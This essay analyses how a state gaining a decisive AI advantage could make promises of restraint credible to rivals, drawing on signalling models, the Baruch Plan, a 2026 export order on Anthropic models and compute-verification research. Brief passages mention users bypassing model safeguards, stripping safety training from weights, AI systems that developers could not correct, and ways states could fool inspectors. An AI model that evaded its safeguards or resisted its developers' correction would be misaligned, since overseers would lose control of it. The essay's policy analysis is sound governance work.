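Rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades can often cooperate with little trust. If A breaks a trade agreement, B can raise its tariffs the following year, and that threat gives A a reason to comply. B can also recover from occasionally misjudging A. If A gained a decisive strategic advantage, B could no longer retaliate and would have to rely on A's intentions. This is the main reason to think trust matters more here than in an ordinary rivalry.

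Timing also matters. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) supports the common intuition that trust grows from small cooperative gestures. Such gestures are useful because a state that makes one can survive being wrong about the other side. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a two-round version of Kydd's model, in which cooperating in the first round shows a state whether it can safely cooperate in the second.

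Suppose the first round has moderate stakes, with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0. In the second round, a state left behind will be dominated, so *S* falls to −40. If A waits until the second round to cooperate, it needs 96% confidence in B. If A cooperates in the first round and B is trustworthy, A gets 10 in each round, or 20 in total. If B is hostile, A gets 0 in the first round, then races and gets 4. If A races from the start, both sides race in the second round whether or not B is trustworthy, so A gets 12 in total against a trustworthy B and 8 against a hostile one. A does better by cooperating early if 20*q* + 4(1 − *q*) is at least 12*q* + 8(1 − *q*), which is true when *q*, its confidence in B, is at least one in three.

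This calculation assumes that a hostile B reveals its hostility in the first round. It may not, and then the case for early trust is much weaker.

A can also lower the confidence it needs in B by visibly holding back first. In the game so far, A and B choose at the same time. If A moves first and a trustworthy B will then hold back too, A can no longer race while B holds back. With payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, A then needs only 40% confidence in B instead of 67%. However, B might misread what A has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula implies that moving first helps A in this example only if the chance of a misreading is below 40%. When being left behind means domination, moving first lowers the required confidence from 96% to 88% at best, and it helps only if the chance of a misreading is below 8%. That condition is hard to meet because it is difficult to see from outside what a data centre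 is doing.

Trust between hostile powers has usually taken years to build. After becoming Soviet leader in March 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987, announced a cut of half a million troops in December 1988 and withdrew from Afghanistan two months later. Many American officials were still suspicious well into 1989. By most estimates, the current leads in AI last less than a year. A government that began to reassure its rivals only when its systems started to pull ahead would have very little time. Its rivals might well see its sudden friendliness as a trick to keep them from acting until it was too late.

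*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. But people in a laboratory are not responsible for a country's survival, and no experiment can reproduce an irreversible shift in power. The premise about time is probably the weakest of the five. Early gestures are easier to make because less depends on them, but for the same reason they may reveal less about what A would do with overwhelming power.

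### Objections

A needs B's trust while it is still gaining the ability to dominate B, because B can act in the meantime. Some people would say that a winner needs nobody's trust, and once A can dominate B, what B thinks does make no practical difference to A. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an online essay, illustrates the danger before that point by reversing the usual roles. In its scenario, China's public models are about six months ahead, informants report rumours of far better ones, and Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance. Members of Congress begin to think that a war with China might be winnable now and unwinnable later. American readers who find this scenario alarming can see why Chinese promises would matter to them, and why American promises would matter to China.

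The reply fails if A can finish in secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because a rival could watch A's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Secrecy would also be a poor basis for a plan, because if B found out halfway, it would have good evidence that A was planning something it wanted to hide.

Others think deterrence is enough. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) recommends relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff based on threats of sabotage. Deterrence has a large advantage over trust because it can work between governments that detest each other. If nuclear retaliation remains possible, as seems likely, B will also have much less to fear from A, and A will need less trust.

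But a threat deters B only if B expects to be better off by complying. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to shape nuclear strategy, observed that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stops. If B thinks A will dominate it anyway, A's threat to retaliate gives B little reason to wait. A can make up for some of the weaknesses of each approach by combining threats, which make attacking look more dangerous to B, with trust, which makes waiting look safer.

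The most direct challenge comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who write in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They think Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. Patell and Guest answer that this overlooks that trust can be built deliberately, by means other than words.

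Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case if B is certain that A will soon be able to dominate it. In the example, B would need 96% confidence in A, and it is hard to think of two great-power rivals that have ever had that much. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that expected the United States both to get a decisive strategic advantage and to want to exploit it. Real governments are less certain, though. If B sees only a one-in-five chance that being left behind would mean domination, and values being left behind without being dominated at 0, its expected payoff from being left behind is −8 instead of −40. The confidence it needs falls to 86%. B might also expect A's lead to be temporary, and so need to trust A only until it caught up. Both considerations make sufficient trust more achievable, though still difficult. Russia, which the example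 concerns, may be a harder case than China because its relations with Washington have been worse.

Trust may also protect a deceiver. In the two-round example, suppose that A secretly values exploiting B at 12. If A exploits B in the first round, it gets 12 and then 4, for a total of 16. If it cooperates at first and exploits B in the second round, it gets 10 and then 12, for a total of 22. A patient aggressor therefore behaves like a friend until it is too late to respond. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes a related problem. The more reliably a state rewards good behaviour, the more reason hostile states have to behave well, and the less their good behaviour reveals about what they want. A state that rewards cooperation less can learn more about its rivals but gives up some cooperation in the short term.

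History also gives B reason for caution. Kydd argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other despite deep mistrust when trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. To reassure B, A would have to do things that an aggressor in its position would refuse to do, and such things are hard to find when the prize is domination.

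Because A might be deceptive, B has reason to withhold trust that A has not earned. This affects even an honest A, which cannot expect B to believe it merely because it has behaved well so far, since a dishonest A would have done the same. And if A does mean to exploit its advantage, B is worse off for trusting it. The case for trust is therefore a case for A to be trustworthy and to show other states that it is.

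American critics may also see reassurance as a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance is meant to benefit the United States, because a war with another great power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

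The concession may be a good bargain. Suppose a war would cost A 1,000, and reassurance would lower the chance of one by three percentage points. It is then worth 30 to A. Suppose also that being able to exploit a decisive strategic advantage would be worth 500 to A, but A has only a 5% chance of getting one. Giving up the option costs it 25, slightly less than it gains. (These numbers are invented, and someone who put A's chance at 10% would reach the opposite conclusion.)

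What A gives up also depends on what it promises. If A promised restraint, it could still defend an ally, refuse to share its technology or bargain hard over trade. But a rival that no longer feared for its survival might feel freer to cause trouble elsewhere, and A would have given up one way of stopping it.

### Companies and governments

Private companies, not the government, build the most advanced AI systems in the United States. Patell and Guest argue that Washington's promises not to abuse the technology still matter, because the government can buy what it needs, as it already does through the Pentagon's contracts with these companies. They also think the government and the companies may become more closely connected as the systems grow more powerful.

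An episode in June 2026 offers better evidence than the contracts do. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company had released them on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

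Accounts that Washington suspended foreigners' access are therefore correct but incomplete. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic understood the government to be worried that users could bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

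This was the first known case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review. Earlier controls focused on chips and chipmaking equipment. The order shows that the government can decide almost overnight who may use a private company's best system, even when the company disagrees. This is evidence against the claim that governments do not matter because companies are in the lead.

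B might be encouraged by this, because a government that can make a company switch off a model could also make it respect an international agreement. Or B might conclude that Washington wants to keep the most capable AI out of foreign hands. That conclusion would be natural in Beijing, whatever officials intended, and a Pentagon official made it easier to draw by publicly defending the order with the words "America First. Always".

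B also cares about more than access. The directive covered who could use two finished models, but it did not limit what Anthropic could train next or what American agencies could do with the results. In an earlier dispute, Anthropic did not give in to the Pentagon, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. A foreign government might be reassured that a company can refuse the Pentagon, but it would also have noticed the punishment.

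If the dispute had gone further, B would have needed to know who actually controlled the technology. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would give great power to whoever controlled it directly, whether that was a company, the head of a project or one part of the security services. That person or group might be able to overrule the elected government that had made promises to B. A's president can sign an agreement for the country, but B would want to know who could give the system orders and whether the president could stop them.

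## Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and the arms race that followed produced more than 50,000 nuclear weapons. The negotiations are probably the closest historical case of a leading state trying to reassure a rival about a new technology, although the American monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage.

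### The Baruch Plan

The offer began as a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the plan relied less on inspections than on an organisation of scientists who would do the dangerous work themselves. Because only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, finding one run by anyone else would be enough to show a violation.

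President Harry Truman would not give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one. He appointed Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, highlights two features of Baruch's version. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules, and the United States would start destroying its bombs only once the plan was in operation.

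In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and tell the authority how to make them once an adequate system of control was working. But one of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to show foreigners its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Baruch also made the American contribution subject to "our constitutional processes", so Congress could still have refused.

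He defended this order by saying that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union, which had no such weapon and relied partly on secrecy for its protection, arguably needed more than words too.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making or keeping them, and destroy all stocks within three months, Australia's UN delegation reported home. International control would come afterwards. According to a July newspaper report, *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past), Gromyko insisted that each country should punish violators within its own borders. In August he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers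 Past).

To Washington this meant disarming on trust. It feared that the Soviet Union would build a bomb in secret, and Soviet scientists were in fact already working on one with information that spies had taken from Los Alamos. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a declassified American chronology published by the rights group ICAAD. An agreement without the Soviet Union was of little use, and the plan failed within months.

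Each government wanted the other to take the first dangerous step, though the risks were not quite equal. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States could have built new bombs, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what American planners had learned about the locations of its mines and factories. But without bombs, the United States would have faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe.

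It is hard to say how much the order mattered. Summerscales writes that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which suggests that Baruch's changes did some harm. But the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, so a more believable American promise might have failed too. Oppenheimer thought the American side was not entirely serious either, calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

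### Power shift and type shift

The United States at least promised to give up its advantage. A promise of restraint is harder to believe, because B must trust that A will have a decisive strategic advantage and never exploit it. Patell and Guest identify two problems that make this trust difficult.

One reason B may doubt A's promise of restraint is the power shift problem: the penalties that deter A today may seem small to A once it is dominant. If A had to forfeit $300 billion for breaking its word, it would lose about 1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. If powerful AI made that economy ten times larger, the same sum would be 0.1%. Sanctions and lost alliances would also hurt A less. B could learn less than it seems from even a long record of good behaviour, because A behaved well while other states could still punish it.

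The other is the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" is a set of characteristics that others cannot see, in this case how much A would want to exploit its advantage. Standard signalling models assume that a player's type is fixed, but a country's type can change. Voters replace governments, and leaders who stay in office change their minds. The United States joined the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 under Barack Obama and left it in 2018 under Donald Trump, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

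Patell and Guest add that B may expect A's leaders to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever had that much power, so even a lifetime of moderation is weak evidence of how they would use it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive A can make the same speeches as a restrained one, so B has little reason to believe them. A costly signal is more informative because it requires a sacrifice that either shows A's intentions or changes its incentives. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, if able people find a degree easier to earn, an employer can learn something about an applicant's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

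Fearon brought this idea into the study of war in a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that the two differ both in when a state incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on the state's later actions. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of signal, two of which the literature had not identified separately.

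| | Cost does not depend on A's later conduct | Cost depends on A's later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **A pays later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

A state ties its hands by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking its word. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would hold it against the government if it broke the promise. The evidence that such "audience costs" matter is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs made assurances more credible. But Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

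The penalties for breaking a promise would probably be weaker still if A had a decisive strategic advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a dominant A. Patell and Guest think A would still lose something, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered and been admired. They doubt that this alone would be enough to make A keep its promise.

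Sunk costs are payments that A makes now and cannot recover, whatever it does later. The purest example is burning money. Suppose a war would cost A 20, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If burning money would prevent the war, a restrained A would burn up to 20, but an aggressive A would burn up to 70, because peace would save it the 20 and let it gain the 50 later. An aggressive A will therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained A is willing to make, then exploit its advantage later.

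In Spence's example, able people find the signal easier to send. Here the aggressive state has more to gain from sending it, so B cannot use the signal to work out which kind of state it is facing. Real sacrifices can be more informative because they usually do more than impose a loss on the state that makes them. Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 were a sacrifice, but they also left the Soviet Union with fewer soldiers for an attack, and an aggressor would have found it harder to copy that reduction in its ability to attack.

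Like sunk costs, installment costs don't depend on what A does, but they fall due in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building it is a sunk cost, and the upkeep, which he puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base, is an installment cost. A base like this may convince an ally that the United States will defend it. As a signal of restraint, however, installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, because an aggressive A would willingly pay them until it was ready to strike. A might also stop paying, so B can believe the promise of restraint only if it also believes that A will keep paying.

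Reducible costs are costs that A incurs now and can recover later by doing what it said it would. States already use them to make threats. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Those preparations would have made a war less harmful to the United States, which made its threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, A must instead recover the cost by not exploiting its advantage, as a tenant gets a deposit back for leaving the flat undamaged.

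Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, because a deposit does not depend on voters' anger or the continued influence of other states. But the deposit would have to be very large, and states have hardly any experience with such deposits. A restrained A would also be taking a risk, because in their model, if B attacks anyway, A loses the deposit as well as suffering the war.

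Quek tested all four signals in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale attached to the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for every kind of signal, but a cost of 2 did so only for reducible costs. This gives reducible costs some support, although the participants judged threats rather than promises of restraint, and none was responsible for a country. The participants also found large sunk costs convincing. B's leaders might make the same mistake about A, which an aggressive A could exploit.

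### What a penalty can achieve

To work out how large a cost would have to be, Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's and Powell's models into a simple game between two sides, A and B. They state it in symbols, and the numbers here are invented. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. A first accepts a penalty that applies only if it exploits its advantage, so this is a case of tying hands. B sees the penalty and decides whether to fight a preventive war, in which each side would lose 20. If B waits, A is certain to get a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it. If A does, B loses 100, an aggressive A gets 50 minus the penalty, and a restrained A gains nothing and loses the penalty. If A holds back, both sides get 0.

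The game is easiest to solve from the end. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive A would exploit its advantage because it would still gain 10. With a penalty of at least 50, it would gain nothing, so it holds back. (At exactly 50 it is indifferent, and the model assumes it holds back.) B can see that A will hold back, so it waits. Both kinds of A prefer a payoff of 0 to the −20 they would get from a war, so both accept the penalty at the start. Patell and Guest also assume that B would take a refusal as a sign of aggression and attack.

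Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both types do the same thing. B is safe, but it has learned nothing about A. If B put the chance that A was aggressive at 40% before A accepted the penalty, it still does afterwards. B relies on A's incentives, as it would under deterrence, except that A has set up the threat against itself, so the penalty has to be reliable as well as large. If A thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty would have to be 100.

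A penalty reveals A's intentions only if a restrained A would accept it and an aggressive A would refuse it. No penalty can do this in the game so far, because an aggressive A that accepts can always hold back afterwards and get a payoff of 0, which is better than the war it would face if it refused.

Patell and Guest find that the two types can separate if an aggressive A also suffers a loss from leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it is terrified that B will catch up. An aggressive A will refuse the penalty only if exploiting the advantage under the penalty and leaving it unused are both at least as bad for it as a war now, which has a payoff of −20. The penalty must therefore be at least 70, and the loss from leaving the advantage unused must be at least 20.

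| Penalty | Loss from leaving the advantage unused | Accept, then exploit | Accept, then hold back | Refuse and face war | What an aggressive A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −20 | Accepts, then exploits |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Accepts, then holds back |
| 70 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 | Accepts, then holds back |
| 60 | 30 | −10 | −30 | −20 | Accepts, then exploits |
| 75 | 30 | −25 | −30 | −20 | Refuses |
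| 85 | 30 | −35 | −30 | −20 | Refuses |

The row with a penalty of 60 should worry B. A penalty that large would deter an ordinary aggressive state, but not one that dreads leaving its advantage unused, because such a state would rather accept the penalty than wait for B to catch up.

Separation looks very unlikely between nuclear powers. If a war would cost A 1,000 instead of 20, separation would require a penalty of at least 1,050, and an aggressive A would have to lose at least 1,000 by leaving its advantage unused. An aggressive A is more willing to pretend when the war would be worse. But the penalty needed to stop an ordinary aggressive A stays at 50, however bad the war would be. B would therefore do better to check whether the penalty is large and certain than to treat A's acceptance of it as evidence of good character.

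### When A's leaders change

Patell and Guest then let A change its type. A restrained A turns aggressive with probability *p* after B has decided to wait but before A has the advantage. The threshold described earlier, B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination, is 20/100 here, so reassurance fails once *p* exceeds 0.2.

However, this does not follow if the penalty is greater than the gain. An A that turns aggressive later faces the same choice as one that was aggressive all along. If the gain from exploiting the advantage is 50 and the penalty is 60, neither will exploit it. B would therefore be safe even if it were certain that A's next president would be aggressive. In the pooling equilibrium, B never assumed that A was restrained.

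In that case, the limit of 0.2 matters only if the gain outgrows the penalty. If the gain rose from 50 to 80 while the penalty stayed at 60, an aggressive A would come out 20 ahead by exploiting its advantage. B would then have to worry about both an A that had turned aggressive and one that had been pretending. If there is a 40% chance that A was aggressive from the start and a 20% chance that a restrained A turns aggressive, the chance that A ends up aggressive is 52%. B should wait only if it thinks the gain has no more than about a 38% chance of outgrowing the penalty, since 0.52 × 0.38 is just under 0.2.

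Patell and Guest hint at this when they write that a signal's costs may no longer bind A's leaders by the time the advantage arrives, but the gain does not grow in their algebra. Type shift is dangerous here mainly because of power shift, since a change of government matters much less if the penalty would also stop the new government.

The exception is when the penalty has separated the two types. In the table, an aggressive A refuses a penalty of 75 because it would rather fight now. A restrained A accepts the penalty, and B correctly concludes that A is restrained. If A then turns aggressive, it can no longer choose the early war. It can only exploit its advantage for −25 or leave it unused for −30, so it exploits. Patell and Guest's limit of 0.2 applies here as stated, with no growth in the gain. A penalty above 80 would remove this danger.

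If A wants B to believe its promise, it should therefore choose a penalty for breaking it that would deter even A's worst plausible successor. But nobody knows how much that successor would gain from dominating the world. A penalty based on today's estimate could be far too small, and one large enough to be safe might be more than any government would accept.

### Rivals who are less than certain

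In the game, B knows that A will get a decisive strategic advantage. A real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, near or lasting, and Patell and Guest argue that each of these doubts reduces the reassurance it needs.

The effect can be large. If B thinks A has only a 40% chance of getting the advantage, B can tolerate a 50% chance that A would then exploit it, because the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In the last example, A had a 52% chance of ending up aggressive. Even a penalty with only a 5% chance of stopping an aggressive A would lower the chance of exploitation to about 49%, which is just low enough.

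A temporary lead helps for a different reason. If a restrained A has a 4% chance of turning aggressive each year and nothing else would stop it, the chance that it has turned reaches about 18% after five years and 34% after ten. B could risk a five-year lead, but not a ten-year one. (This supposes that B is sure A will have the advantage and would lose 100 if A exploited it.)

B's doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible could fade as A's AI improved. A penalty that was once enough might then no longer be enough.

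## Measures that could make restraint believable

A can start almost immediately on some of the measures that might persuade B, but B would have to take much of their value on faith. Other measures would make breaking a promise visible, damaging to A, or even impossible, but they need unfinished technology or concessions that no great power has made. Most of these proposals come from Patell and Guest, who cast the United States as A. They expect any single measure to be too weak but hope several together might be enough.

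### Diplomacy, appointments and law

Regular talks are the easiest measure. If A's officials describe the same limited aims for years, under more than one president, B has some reason to believe them, although an aggressive government could easily say the same things. Talks also help A find out whether B feels reassured, which A might otherwise learn only when B attacks.

A could also appoint military and political leaders who have argued for respecting other countries' sovereignty throughout their careers. B can read their speeches and look at what they did in earlier posts. But power could still change these leaders, and the next president can replace them.

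B would worry most about weapons it has never heard of. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs. If the defence secretary "waives" a programme, the Pentagon can leave it out of the normal reports and inform only the leaders of a few congressional committees and some of their staff. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons developed with powerful AI. B still couldn't see the programmes themselves, and A could evade the rule by claiming that a weapon was developed without AI. Announcing the ban might also alarm B by suggesting that such weapons were close.

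Congress could tighten its control over first strikes, meaning attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. American presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day legal limit did not apply. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but it would have to be worded to cover AI-directed strikes, which might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed would not have covered such strikes, because it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

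Covert action leaves a larger gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can tell only eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. The president can also skip prior notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest want Congress to replace it with a fixed deadline. A deadline would make it harder for a president to act alone, but B would still have to trust that the president obeyed the law and that Congress would object to an attack that seemed to be succeeding.

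These measures suit a country whose laws outsiders can read and whose legislature sometimes blocks the government. If China were the leading state, Americans would probably find the equivalent Chinese reforms much less reassuring.

### Constraints built into AI systems

A could instead try to make its AI refuse to help dominate other countries. Developers already train their models to follow model specifications, which are documents that describe how they want a model to behave. The United States promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Patell and Guest propose writing that principle into the specifications of American models.

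B could read a published specification and test the public version of a model against it, but could not see whether the Pentagon used a version with different instructions. Even an honest A could not guarantee that the model would follow the specification, because users regularly get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply remove much of the training meant to make it comply. A written principle is therefore a modest signal of what A intends, and B could not rely on it in a crisis.

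Safeguards built into hardware might be harder to get around. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would pair each AI chip with a security processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says this processor could let others check claims about what the chip has done and will do. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking computations that broke an agreement.

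B would first need to trust the processor. If A designed it, B would suspect a hidden way in, and some people already suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that A and B could each supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. With 100 compromised devices the chance would be under 10%, and a thief might need only one to get a powerful model out of the system. A could also keep a stockpile of older chips that had no such processor.

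FlexHEGs do not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing them could take several years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a related paper that favours developing them, acknowledges they pose "significant technical challenges".

Even perfect control over what an AI agrees to do would not solve the problem of dual-use inventions. Suppose A's model refuses every request to hunt for submarines, but A asks it to find a better superconductor for hospital scanners. If it succeeds, A's navy might use the same material in detectors that find B's submarines, without the model having broken any rule. A could forbid its AI from doing any research that might have military uses, but this would rule out much of the research that makes powerful AI worth having.

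Another difficulty is that if AI does most of the work of building its successors, each generation has to pass the constraint on to the next. If the constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, the chance that it survives ten is only about 60%. A could train each system to refuse to build a successor without the constraint, but a system that its developers could not correct would be dangerous if its goals turned out to be wrong. A malicious government could also use the same method to make its own principles permanent.

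### What inspectors could check

Inspections require less faith in A's character. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that A used its declared chips as it said it did and that it has no large undeclared collection of chips.

The first part is easier. Suppose A declares a training run and gives the inspectors a secure way to examine its code and data. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check whether the results match. Power meters could provide a separate estimate of the site's total computing. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of that total, A would have to explain the other 20%. Devices on the cables between chips could also record the traffic, and security features inside the chips could keep logs.

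A could try to cheat by designing false code and data that would pass the partial rerun, or by tampering with the meters. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually counter such tricks, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits by human inspectors as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The usual model for such visits is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for use with AI. IAEA inspectors can count nuclear material and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. A secretly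 trained AI model leaves no such residue to sample, and its owner can copy it to another site in minutes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the options, rates how well states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement.

| What states agree to do | Could they check it in 2025? | Could they check it after five years of serious effort? |
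|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings are less encouraging for restraint than they look. States might learn to check a rule against training systems above a certain size, because it concerns what happens in data centres, but a promise of restraint covers only how A uses what it builds, perhaps through weapons, and states are likely to find that hard to check even after five years. If B wants a promise that inspectors can confirm, it would do better to ask A to limit what it builds.

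### Inspection without giving away secrets

A has good reasons not to let B's inspectors look around freely, because they might learn how to copy A's best model or where to aim missiles at the chips that A's armed forces depend on. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. To outsiders, a state protecting legitimate secrets can look just like one that is cheating.

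Cryptography offers a partial solution. As A's computers run, they could produce a short code for each piece of data, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the data itself. Later, A would bring the original data to a neutral data centre that A and B had jointly built and guarded. If the fingerprints matched, B would know that A had not substituted harmless data. B's tests would then run on the data inside the centre, and only the results would come out. B could also keep its tests secret so that A could not train a model just to pass them.

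In a small demonstration, the charity OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, to let each side run agreed code on the other's private data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. Military secrets would need much stronger protection.

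Newer research aims to reduce how much each side has to trust the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both governments would have to trust. This could produce good evidence about a declared site, but it does not address computing that A never declared.

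### Proving that no secret system exists

A state can easily prove that it has a capable AI by showing what the system can do. Proving that it has no others is much harder, because a rival could always suspect that one is hidden in a building it has not searched. Inspectors can reduce this doubt by counting chips. If they know how many the state has and can account for nearly all of them, any secret project must be small.

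The count of leading AI chips has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch looked only for large sites and identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total.

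Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the company's leading model in 2023. Hiding a million such chips would take about 100 sites just below the limit, all of which would be very difficult to keep secret. But Baker and colleagues count even a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale use, so a single site that satellites might miss could break the kind of rule they have in mind. A could also train a model openly and run a secret copy on far fewer chips.

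Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors started tracking every new chip this year, A could still hide chips it already had, but that stockpile could not grow much and would slowly become outdated.

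A party that wants to cheat will look for the place where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of secret sites, A would build a secret site, and B would have only a 40% chance of detecting it. Better inspections at declared sites would not raise that chance.

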